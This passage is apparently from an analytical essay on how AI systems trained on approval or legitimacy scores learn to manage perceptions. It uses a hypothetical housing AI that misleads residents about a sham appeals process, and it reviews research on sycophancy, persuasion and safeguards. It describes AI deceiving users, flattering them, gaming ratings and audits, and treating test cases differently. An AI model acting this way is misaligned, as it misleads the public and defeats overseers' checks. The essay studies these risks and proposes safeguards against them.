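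Chandna and colleagues then repaired one of the three cases, the stories with general preferences. They used a newer model, gave it and the grader the full text, and had the model write out its reasoning before answering. Training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. When they took the missing text out again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. So something besides the missing text contributed to the original result, perhaps the older model or the lack of written reasoning, but they did not test these changes separately.

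The critics did not repeat the tests with human judges, so the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from the models Wen and colleagues trained still stands. Their critique undermines the claim that ordinary training produces this effect. The critics accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and one of them, Carroll, helped lead the chatbot experiments with simulated users.

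The flawed version is arguably a better model of the housing survey than the repaired one. Most residents in the sample have never read a case file, just as the grader had never read the story. The system can't find a subsidy for every applicant, and the model couldn't find answers in text that had been removed. Training on approval improved the work in the repaired version, but that version is closer to what the city would get if people who had seen the files judged the decisions and the system could make better ones.

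### Votes for campaign statements

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to compete for customers, social media users and voters. For the election task, a model read the biography of a real candidate for the US Congress and wrote two campaign statements. Another language model played twenty voters who chose between the statements, and training made the first model more likely to write statements like the winner. In a more elaborate version, the first model also learned to predict the voters' reasons. El and Zou instructed it to stay truthful throughout.

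After training with the more elaborate method, a version of Llama won about 55 percent of the votes against the untrained version, a gain of 4.9 points over an even split. The share of its statements that contained disinformation rose from 5.1 to 6.4 percent, according to a third model that compared them with the biographies. Qwen gained 3.0 points, and its disinformation rose from 5.7 to 7.2 percent. Populist language, such as warnings of an assault on the Constitution by the "radical progressive left", rose by about two points for Llama and three for Qwen.

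The abstract reports a 4.9 percent gain in votes alongside 22.3 percent more disinformation, but these figures come from different models. The matching increase in disinformation for Llama is 26 percent in relative terms, but only 13 more false statements in every thousand.

Those extra falsehoods cannot explain most of the gain in votes. Even if each one had turned a certain defeat into a unanimous victory, they would have added only 1.3 points to Llama's result. The rest of the gain must have come from other changes, possibly including clearer writing and rhetoric the tests did not measure. Deception in this experiment looks more like a by-product of seeking votes than the main reason for the gain.

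Training on approval did not always increase disinformation. When El and Zou trained Llama to write social media posts about news articles, its posts became more popular with the simulated audience while disinformation fell from 7.8 to 5.5 percent. Qwen's disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent on the same task. Both results are consistent with the argument's second premise, because a reward that doesn't depend on how a system wins approval does not guarantee that the system will lie.

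The simulated voters are the weakest part of the study. According to *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment*, a summary of the research, their personas came from characters in popular films, including a washed-up actor from the comedy *Galaxy Quest*. As a check, El and Zou repeated the experiments with simulated voters based on demographic profiles. They tested the sales pitches on real people, but not the campaign statements. Those people chose the trained Llama's pitch over the original model's 56 percent of the time.

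### A chatbot that flattered everyone

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it praised bad ideas and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and published an account of what went wrong.

According to that account, the developers had added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

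OpenAI's standard tests had looked good before the release, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release. The company later called this the wrong decision.

The episode is the best evidence that the problem can reach a product with hundreds of millions of users, although OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings. It also gives reason to hope that people will notice the problem, but this flattery was crude and visible to anyone who opened the app. Users would be less likely to notice a chatbot that misled only 2 percent of them, because the rest would have nothing to complain about.

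### What Claude's users approved of

Ratings of another chatbot, Claude, provide more detail. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude, which is made by Anthropic, where some of the researchers worked. They looked for conversations with *disempowerment potential*, meaning those that could lead people to form false beliefs, adopt value judgements that aren't their own, or act against their own values. For example, the chatbot might confirm a user's suspicion that relatives are spying on them, or write a break-up message that the user sends unchanged.

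Severe cases were rare. Anthropic puts them at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Milder cases were much more common, and conversations about relationships carried the highest risk.

Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, of all three kinds, received a thumbs-up more often than average. But when the transcript contained signs that users had actually acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't theirs, approval fell well below average, and many of those users expressed regret. Approval stayed above average when there were signs that users had come to hold false beliefs.

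That exception matters a great deal for a legitimacy score. People can rate a chatbot poorly for a message they regret sending, but someone who has accepted a false belief usually doesn't know that anything has gone wrong, and may be grateful for what seems like an insight. The southern residents who believe in the appeals process are in the same position. A survey could detect their dissatisfaction with a late payment, but not with a deception they haven't discovered.

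These results are observational. People choose which conversations to rate, and they may rate the very good and very bad ones most often. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Users had often asked for exactly what they got, with questions such as "am I wrong?" or "what should I do?", so the results do not show that Claude had learned to manipulate them, though they do show what training on the raw ratings would tend to reward.

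Developers rarely train on raw ratings alone, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, had Claude answer each one 32 times, and selected the answers the reward model scored highest. This did not much change how common disempowering answers were, so the reward model neither reproduced users' apparent preference for such answers nor corrected for it.

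### From liking an answer to accepting an authority

Most of these results concern approval of an answer. A thumbs-up for a chatbot is close to what Easton called specific support, whereas perceived legitimacy is supposed to last even when people are disappointed. A flattering reply might get a thumbs-up without making anyone more willing to accept an unwelcome decision from the same system.

The campaign statements are a little more relevant to authority, since an election gives someone power. But the simulated voters were comparing two descriptions of the same candidate, and the model that wrote the descriptions would not have gained any power.

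The investment game comes closest, because players voted on who should divide their money in future rounds and had to live with the result. When the alternative was an equal split, they were in effect choosing between an active referee and one that left the default alone, and two thirds chose the active one. But the voting screen identified the referees only by a letter, a symbol and a colour, so players were judging which rule they preferred and did not have to consider whether an AI had any right to make it. Koster and colleagues say explicitly that their results do not support government by AI.

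Some Claude users treated the chatbot as an authority over their own lives, with remarks such as "you know better than me". Severe cases appeared in about 1 in 3,900 conversations, and Sharma and colleagues found that signs of harm were more common when users deferred in this way. But these users handed over their own decisions voluntarily, and some were playing a role. Their deference doesn't settle whether a machine may decide which other people receive housing.

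The mechanism carries over from approval to authority. In the chatbot experiments, as in the courtroom experiment by Wei and colleagues, the reward did not depend on whether a system had been honest, and training often amplified dishonest methods that worked. A legitimacy score does not depend on honesty either, and it creates the same incentive to control people's beliefs. The sizes of the effects do not carry over. A chatbot receives thousands of ratings, each tied to one conversation, while the housing system has only its quarterly score. But a chatbot's user has at least read the reply, and most of the residents in the survey have seen none of the system's work.

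The wording of the survey also matters. The evidence from ratings applies fairly directly if residents who say the system has the right to decide mainly mean that they are satisfied with it, as often happens in polls about courts and governments. The evidence is much weaker for a survey that does isolate people's willingness to accept decisions they dislike.

None of these studies trained a system on people's belief that it had the right to decide for them. Researchers could adapt the investment game to do this by letting the AI referee send messages to the players, hiding the other players' payouts in half of the games, and asking everyone before the vote whether the referee had the right to divide their money. If the argument about manufactured consent is correct, a referee trained on those answers would rely more on its messages, and less on fair payouts, in the games where players could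 not see what the others received.

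## How much AI can change people's opinions

The argument's fourth premise is that the system can manage perceptions. Many of the experiments on approval used language models as judges, and these may be easier or harder to sway than real residents. Researchers have also tested AI persuasion on tens of thousands of people, mostly by having them discuss politics with a chatbot.

### How a persuasion trial works

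In a typical trial, participants first rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns each of them to a chatbot that tries to change their opinion or to one that talks about something neutral. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again. The effect is

average rating after the persuasive chat − average rating after the neutral chat.

If the averages are 56 and 46, the effect is 10 points. With random assignment and a large sample, a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

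An average shift of 10 points could mean that everybody moved by 10, or that a fifth of people moved by 50 and the rest didn't move. Someone who moves from 20 to 30 still disagrees with the statement and would answer no to a yes-or-no question.

Small effects can decide a close vote, but only if they reach a lot of people. Suppose a candidate leads by 505,000 votes to 495,000. The rival needs to convert 5,001 of the leader's supporters to win. If 3 in every 100 conversations change a vote, that takes about 167,000 conversations, or one with about a third of the leader's supporters. A legitimacy score has no such threshold. The housing system earns a little more reward for every resident who switches from no to yes, so even an effect too small to swing an election increases its reward.

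### Persuasion by volume of facts

The largest of these trials comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute and several universities. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models, which argued for one of 707 political positions. Participants could leave after two exchanges without losing their pay, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. The conversations moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points.

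A 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved readers' opinions by 6.1 points, about two thirds as much as conversation with the same model did. The result for written messages is more relevant to a system that writes letters.

Larger models were more persuasive, but training mattered more than size. Ten times as much computing power would add an estimated 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness, apparently because OpenAI had trained the newer one differently. The newer version's share of accurate claims was also 12.5 points lower.

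Hackenburg and colleagues then optimized for persuasion directly. They used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a reward model that predicted how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Choosing replies this way added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point shift that open models had achieved without it, and made a small version of Llama about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. The gain was only 0.6 points for models that large companies had already trained extensively.

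Selecting for persuasion lowered the open models' share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points, even though nobody asked for falsehoods. The drop is small, but it supports the argument's second premise with evidence from human participants. Engineers who select letters by their effect on a survey are selecting for persuasion in much the same way.

Tailoring arguments to the individual made them only slightly more persuasive. Giving the models people's initial opinions, and sometimes their age, gender and politics, added 0.4 points on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that customized messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Mentioning each applicant's circumstances may therefore do little to make the southern letters more persuasive.

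Making many factual claims helped models persuade people. Models told to present facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be persuasive. Models told to appeal to people's moral values moved opinion less than those told only to be persuasive. Across all the conversations, fact-checking rated 81 percent of claims as accurate, but the newer GPT-4o's figure fell from 78 to 62 percent when it was told to focus on information. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, and 30 percent of its claims were inaccurate.

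The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more convincing. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News. A model that has to supply more and more supporting facts may run short of true ones. If so, this would be a particular problem for the southern version, because few true facts make a useless appeals process look good.

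### Candidates, champion debaters and petitions

Opinions about famous politicians are harder to change. Before the 2024 presidential election, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans chat with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that three rounds of messages raised support for the candidate by 2 to 3 points, while political advertising typically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. Brewminate reports an effect of about ten points in similar trials in Canada and Poland. The effect also reached double digits for a Massachusetts proposal to legalize psychedelic drugs. One plausible reason for the smaller effect in the presidential race is that few Americans still had much to learn about Trump by 2024.

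*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared recent models with people who were good at persuasion and had strong reasons to try. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, were paid to prepare and could win up to £1,000.

| Who did the persuading | Shift in opinion, in points |
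|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI limited to a debater's speed and message length | About 9.7 |
| AI without limits | About 13 to 14 |

The AI's lead over the best debaters disappeared when its messages were limited to about 55 words and it had to wait a minute and a half between them. Under those limits it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 37 without them. Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' feeling that the other side had lied or made things up.

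A letter gives an AI no advantage in speed. Stanford Sociology's *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* describes trials in which single AI-written messages moved opinion by about 2 to 4 points, roughly as much as messages by ordinary people. A city press office could presumably write letters as persuasive as the southern ones. The AI would have an advantage because it could easily try thousands of versions and keep whichever raises the score.

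An AI can also get people to act without changing their opinions much. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In two experiments with a total of 14,779 people, talking to an AI made them 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign. In the second experiment, support for the petition rose by only 0.15 standard deviations. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathized with the cause.

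Including behaviour in a legitimacy score, as Gilley did with voting and taxes, might therefore make the score easier to inflate. If the city counted signatures on a statement of trust in the housing system, the system could collect them from residents who already mildly favoured it, without persuading any critics.

### Persuasion that corrects mistakes

An AI that can change people's beliefs can also correct them. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported on conversations between GPT-4 Turbo and more than 2,000 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant explained the theory and the evidence for it, and the model responded to that evidence over three rounds. Belief fell by about 20 percent on average and was still down two months later. *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary by 虎嗅网 on a news feature in *Science*, mentions a flaw in the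 team's analysis procedure, so the exact figure may be unreliable.

In 2026 experiments by Costello and colleagues, models arguing for and against conspiracy theories had similar average effects, but truth had some advantages. Arguments against a theory produced more of the very large changes of mind. They also greatly improved the social media posts that participants wrote as an exercise, while arguments for a theory had little effect on the posts. Researchers reversed the damage by correcting the false claims afterwards.

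The last result is encouraging for the housing city, but the researchers knew which participants they had misled and about what. The southern residents would have to rely on the system to correct itself.

### How quickly the effects fade

A month after the largest trial, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained. About a third remained in the election trial. Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782 participants from the contest with debaters rate the same statements again 5 to 10 months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

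The AI also raised more money for Save the Children than professional canvassers whose firm had worked for the charity for seven years. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with those who had a neutral chat, they gave 21 pence more after talking to the AI and 7 pence more after talking to a canvasser. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

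The fading of the letters' effect on opinion would give the city only limited protection, because a system that optimizes a quarterly survey is rewarded only for opinions on the days when pollsters call. Letters that arrived the week before a survey would earn more reward than letters that arrived just after the previous one, so retraining could teach the system to send them shortly before each survey even if nobody told it the dates. The system could also send more letters the next quarter.

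### People who do not have to listen

Participants in these trials were paid, but in a real-world setting only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to discuss politics with an AI, according to 虎嗅网. In the invented election, that rate would give the rival about 4,600 conversations with the leader's supporters and 138 extra votes. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) therefore considers both whether people receive a message and whether they accept it.

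The best evidence about everyday use comes from an eight-week trial. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did too but then had one openly persuasive conversation. The quiet arguments changed answers to a yes-or-no question about the policy by 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation changed them by 21.

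Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users to discuss politics. This argument is convincing for general-purpose chatbots but applies less well to a housing authority, which can raise the subject itself. An applicant will read a letter about a rent subsidy in full. But the other residents, who make up most of the survey's respondents, have no reason to read anything from the system.

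Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, points out that the effects found in these trials have not shown up in the real world, although every campaign and intelligence agency can buy the technology. This is a fair objection to forecasting real-world effects from a nine-minute paid conversation. But campaigns have only recently begun to use these tools. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes American campaigns still experimenting with AI text messages before the 2026 midterm elections. Successful persuasion is also hard to observe from outside, because a persuaded voter looks like any other voter.

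The covert campaigns exposed so far suggest that getting attention is the difficult part. In October 2026, The Record covered OpenAI's report that it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns. The Iranian operators' AI-written comments appeared to attract little notice. Some of the Russian operators' claims spread far enough for officials to deny them, but those operators also ran a front research centre with real staff. The housing system would already have the audience and official letterhead that such campaigns have to fake.

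### A false impression of what others think

An AI can also try to change what people think others believe. With enough accounts, it can make an unusual opinion look common, much as the fake comments sent to American regulators about net neutrality did. Seeing others agree is often a sensible reason to take a view seriously, and an AI can exploit this by simulating a crowd.

Small false signals of agreement can have lasting effects. In an experiment published in 2013, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor gave randomly chosen comments on a news site a single fake upvote as soon as they appeared. Their final ratings were about 25 percent higher than those of unaltered comments. Fake downvotes had no lasting effect, because other users voted the comments back up. A system that inflates its own popularity may therefore meet less resistance than one that tries to make its critics look unpopular.

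Agreement influences people most when it seems unanimous. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch had people judge the length of lines after several actors gave the same wrong answer. Participants went along with the actors about a third of the time, but only about a quarter as often when one other person gave the right answer. Even a few visible critics of the housing system could therefore reduce the influence of a large simulated crowd.

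Both experiments took place before language models could write convincing comments, so they show that false agreement can influence people but not how well AI accounts would maintain it. These accounts can now reply to doubters and vary their wording. Hackenburg and colleagues, in their paper on expert persuaders, cite reports that AI writes a growing share of social media posts and that covert operations use it for two-way conversations.

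The housing system may not need fake residents to raise its score. If publishing a high score raises the next one, as the Russian experiments on Putin's popularity suggest it could, then any increase produced by misleading letters will also improve opinions of the system among people who never received a letter.

### Would it work for an AI's own authority?

These trials dealt with policies, candidates, charities and conspiracy theories. None had an AI argue that it, or the institution using it, had the right to decide. Applying their results to the fourth premise is therefore an extrapolation, and the true effect could be larger or smaller.

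The effect could be larger among residents because most of them have never thought much about who should allocate housing aid. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which voters were easier to persuade about candidates they knew less about. Residents also hear no opposing side, whereas American voters in 2024 could hardly avoid one. Participants in the election trial knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), but a letter about an appeal looks like ordinary administration.

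People may also resist a machine less than they would an official. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to convince a machine. This would matter if residents could discuss their cases with the system, though people may argue harder about their rent than about when to exercise.

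However, residents might discount the letter if they remember that the system is writing about itself and has an obvious interest in its own reputation. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss a mistaken belief about economics with ChatGPT. A short message saying that the model was biased against the participant's party reduced its persuasive effect by 28 percent, and participants pushed back more. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that even a general warning before the conversation helps. But nearly three quarters of the effect remained after the accusation of bias, and the AI in that experiment was arguing for what most economists believe.

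A refused applicant also has a strong reason to doubt a reassuring letter. Perceived legitimacy should be more stable than an opinion about a tax, but Armaly changed people's loyalty to the US Supreme Court with a few sentences, which weakens that expectation.

To illustrate the effect on the score with invented numbers, suppose a letter raises the share of yes answers among its readers by 3 percentage points, a conversation raises it by 10, and 40 percent of either effect remains after a month. The score then rises by the share of residents reached × the immediate effect × the fraction of that effect left on the day of the survey.

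| Invented case | Residents reached | Immediate effect | Part remaining | Rise in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters to refused applicants, a month before the survey | 5% | 3 points | 40% | 0.06 points |
| Letters to every household that half the residents read, a month before | 50% | 3 points | 40% | 0.6 points |
| The same letters just before the survey | 50% | 3 points | 100% | 1.5 points |
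| An optional chat with the system just before the survey | 1% | 10 points | 100% | 0.1 points |
| A chat that most residents cannot avoid, just before the survey | 60% | 10 points | 100% | 6 points |

On these figures, letters to refused applicants could directly produce only a small part of the six-point gain in the southern half of the city. Most of the gain would have to come from residents who never saw a letter but had heard that refusals can be appealed, and persuasion trials do not measure that effect. The research on sham voice is a better guide to it, though the participants, unlike these residents, had a chance to speak.

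Effects this small would also be hard for the system to learn from. If the pollsters interview 1,000 residents, chance can move the result by about three points in either direction, which would hide a gain of 0.6 points in any one quarter. Such gains would be much easier to find if the city polled residents every week or let the system ask for ratings after every letter.

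## Safeguards and how each can fail

Surveying residents less often would make it harder for the housing system to learn which letters work, but also which improvements work. Better safeguards change what earns reward, what the city measures or who can overrule the system. Some counter the argument's fifth premise, that the usual checks do not reliably distinguish real change from perception management. Others block the argument earlier, for example by making perception management difficult or impossible.

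### Keeping the score out of training

The second premise concerns a system trained to raise the legitimacy score, so the most direct remedy is to train it on something else. Experienced case officers could independently decide a random sample of applications, and the engineers could reward the system for reaching the same decisions. Pollsters would still survey residents, and the council would investigate a sharp fall in the score. But the engineers would not use the survey results in training, so the system would get no reward for misleading residents in its letters. The flattering GPT-4o update gives this approach some support, because the problem appeared after OpenAI added a reward based on users' ratings.

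The score can still influence the system through the engineers' choices. Suppose they train ten versions that decide equally well but write letters that vary in persuasiveness, with a standard deviation of two points on the survey. On average, the most persuasive of the ten will be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or about three points. If the engineers release whichever version polls best, they can gain those three points without improving any decisions, even though the score is never used in training. The council could forbid them to replace a version merely because another polls better, but a mayor facing an election would be tempted to make an exception.

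Other rewards can also depend on what people believe. A system rewarded for fewer complaints or appeals would score well by convincing applicants that complaining is pointless.

### Taking away the letters

The fourth premise fails if the system has no way to manage perceptions. In the housing case, the AI could be limited to ranking applications, while a legal office writes every letter from fixed templates and the council runs the appeals. DeepMind's investment game worked much like this, since the AI referee could win votes only through its payouts.

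But people also form opinions from the decisions themselves. Suppose the system has $1.2 million to allocate. It could give 200 families $6,000 each, enough to keep them in their homes, or 1,200 families $1,000 each, which would hardly help any of them but might please six times as many households. It could also favour districts where more people answer polls. The score would then rise while the decisions got worse.

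The restriction can also make refusals harder to challenge, because an applicant needs to know the specific reason and a template may not give it. Training may also teach the system to influence people through whatever it still controls, as it did when the filtered booking chatbot learned to talk users out of travelling.

### Removing credit for influence on beliefs

Engineers could let the system keep writing letters but stop rewarding it for the letters' effect on opinion. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a way to do this for anything "delicate", meaning hard to specify a reward for and vulnerable to deliberate manipulation. People's political beliefs might be an example. The method targets the second premise by making the reward depend on how the score rose.

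Let a be the system's action and ā a default action, such as sending a one-line refusal. Let B_a and B_ā be the beliefs that residents would hold after each. Ordinary training uses the reward U(a, B_a). A path-specific objective uses

U(a, B_ā),

the reward that the action would have earned if residents had held the beliefs they would have had after the default.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path, and the robot can push them into a river. An ordinary system pushes the person and collects 10 points. The path-specific calculation scores the short way as if the person were still standing there, so pushing gains nothing and the robot takes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the robot will use the short way, because the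 method removes only the incentive to cause the fall.

The method would remove too much if applied literally to the housing survey. Real changes and letters both affect the score through residents' beliefs, so if the calculation holds those beliefs fixed, every action earns the same reward. The engineers would have to remove only the direct influence of the system's messages and keep the influence that passes through better procedures. They would then estimate the score the northern version would have received if it had introduced its working appeals but sent only one-line refusals. That score might be 54 percent instead of 58, because many residents would never have heard about the appeals. In the south the score would probably be 52 percent, so the misleading letters would earn nothing. However, the northern version would also lose credit for truthful announcements.

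Nobody can observe these imagined beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments alone cannot reveal such effects over more than one time step, so engineers need a simulation or strong assumptions. If their simulation wrongly predicts that residents would have trusted the southern appeals anyway, the system gets credit for that trust.

A system with no incentive to influence people can still do so by accident. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on simulated users who became more interested in whatever articles they saw. The method slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The method is therefore safe only where beliefs are "stable", meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences may be stable because they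 already withstand competing pressures. Opinions about a housing office that most residents have never dealt with are less likely to be stable.

### Penalizing changes of opinion

Another approach targets the third premise by penalizing perception management. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues use records of what users saw and chose to train a model that predicts how a new recommender would change their preferences. They then pick comparison preferences they are willing to call safe. During training, the recommender gets more reward if its choices would also have suited people with those preferences.

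Carroll and colleagues tried two baselines together. One was each user's initial preferences, and the other was what they call "natural" preferences, which users would have developed if they had seen random recommendations. The table shows how much simulated users would have valued the recommended content under each set of preferences.

| Preferences used to judge the content | Recommender trained on engagement alone | Recommender trained with both baselines |
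|---|---|---|
| Those the recommender had produced | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Users' initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The first recommender changed users' preferences so much that, judged by their original preferences, its choices had slightly negative value. The baselines largely prevented this but reduced engagement by 30 percent. However, all the users were simulated, and the researchers deliberately built a setting in which a system could benefit from shifting preferences. When they evaluated the recommenders using only their learned model of users, they overestimated the first one but still ranked the two correctly.

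Choosing the baseline is hard. If the city in the housing example used residents' opinions at the start, the system would lose reward whenever someone began to trust the northern appeals for good reasons. Random recommendations have no obvious equivalent in a housing office. The city could instead leave one district to human case officers and use opinion there as the baseline, but people in that district would also hear about the AI from friends and the news.

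The penalty could also protect a deception that began before it was introduced. If the city introduced it two years after the first southern letters, residents' starting opinions would include the false belief that appeals can succeed, and the system would lose reward for correcting that belief. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their lists of safe changes will never be complete, so the method will also sometimes penalize harmless influence.

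### Collecting ratings after the consequences

People often rate advice before they know whether it was good. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had language models act as shopping assistants for simulated customers. The assistants could see every product's features, but customers had to ask about them. Training on ratings given at the end of the conversation taught the assistants to make false claims, such as that a television had a resolution it lacked. Customers' satisfaction rose during training, but the value of their choices fell.

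In their alternative, a separate model simulates what happens after the customer decides, and the evaluator sees the outcome before rating the assistant. This targets the second premise, because the assistant can no longer earn approval by raising false hopes. Liang and colleagues argue that the method works even if the simulator makes mistakes, as long as its predictions do not depend on what the assistant told the customer.

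They then tested both kinds of assistant on 200 people, who rated the service twice, before and after learning about the outcome.

| Result | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate, based on whether buyers returned the product | 64% | 23% |
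| Value of the customer's choice (from −1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |

Only the second ratings distinguished the misleading assistant from the honest one. This is the strongest experimental support for any of the training safeguards, because real people gave the ratings. But the task was simple, since a product either met a stated requirement or did not, and participants found out within minutes.

Waiting does not help by itself. In the later mathematical work by Carroll and colleagues on people like Bob, judging everything at the end gave an AI *more* reason to influence people. Hindsight helps when the judge gets the facts from a source the AI does not control. A southern applicant can learn very little from one failed appeal, so the city would have to show raters the results of all 400, from records the system could not edit. A simulator built from the official description of the appeals process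 would not be a substitute, because it would predict that some appeals succeed.

Some people also never learn the consequences. In the shopping study, participants who bought nothing received no further information before their second rating. In the city, if a letter persuaded an applicant not to appeal, the applicant would never know whether an appeal could have worked. A family that lost its home might move away and drop out of the survey.

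### Following the files

The most direct attack on the fifth premise is to check what the procedure does instead of asking what people think of it. An inspector could draw appeals at random and follow each one until somebody makes a decision. If southern appeals succeeded as often as northern ones, 22.5 percent of the time, the chance that 20 random ones would all fail is

0.775²⁰ ≈ 0.006,

or less than 1 percent. An inspector with a few days to spare could therefore find strong evidence of a problem that the survey cannot detect at any sample size. Reading the system's own reasoning would be a poor substitute, because a model's visible reasoning is becoming a weaker guide to its aims, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026.

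A low success rate could also mean that the system usually decides cases correctly the first time. The inspector can check by submitting test applications that contain an obvious mistake and then appealing. A working process would correct the mistakes, but the southern queue would not.

A system can also optimize for passing its audits. The inspector should have case officers decide a sample of the original applications afresh, including those from people who never appealed, to catch a system that refuses eligible people so that it can reverse itself later. The system might also learn to recognize test cases and treat them better, much as Volkswagen's software reduced emissions when it detected a test. To make this harder, the inspector should choose test cases that closely resemble real ones, without telling the engineers. The audit will still cover only the facts that someone thought to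 check.

### Telling people the facts and asking again

An independent team should tell a random half of the survey sample how the appeals work and how many have succeeded, and give the other half a neutral text of the same length. The difference in acceptance between the two halves shows how much of the legitimacy score depends on ignorance. In a hypothetical result, acceptance in the south is 58 percent among people who read the neutral text and 30 percent among the informed, while in the north it is 58 and 57 percent. With 500 people in each half, the margin of error for the difference is about six points, so the test would expose the deception in the south but might miss a smaller one.

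The shopping study is the closest evidence that a test like this would work, because learning the outcome lowered participants' ratings of the misleading assistant but not of the honest one. However, a failed purchase affects the buyer personally, while most people in the housing sample have never applied for aid and may react less strongly to learning that other people's appeals are useless.

This safeguard targets the fifth premise, but a system could learn to defeat it. The system's letters might mention that critics sometimes quote the low success rate of appeals, and explain that few appeals succeed because the first decisions are careful. Residents who had read this would be less shocked by the disclosure. Either side could also slant the disclosure, so the system's supporters and critics should agree on the text or each write half of it.

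Once the test shows that acceptance collapses when people learn the facts, the city also has an obligation to share those facts beyond the half of the sample that heard them.

### An independent pollster

An independent statistical office would stop the system from rewording the question or choosing whom to ask, so it counters part of the fourth premise. The office would fix the wording in advance, draw names from the population register, report refused applicants separately and keep the survey dates secret. Wording alone can change the results a great deal, as it did in the surveys about loyalty to the US Supreme Court.

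Separate results for refused applicants would be especially useful, because those applicants at least know how the system treated them. But an independent pollster, like a list experiment, still counts approval based on a sincere mistake as acceptance. The pollster may also be less independent than it looks if the city pays for the survey and can hire someone else next year.

### A binding appeal and a real way out

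A binding appeal lets someone outside the system change its decisions. It weakens the third premise because the city has to pay for a real appeal regardless of the score, so the system saves nothing by offering a fake one. Appeals also produce a public record of the system's mistakes, which engineers can use to repair it, as they did in the north.

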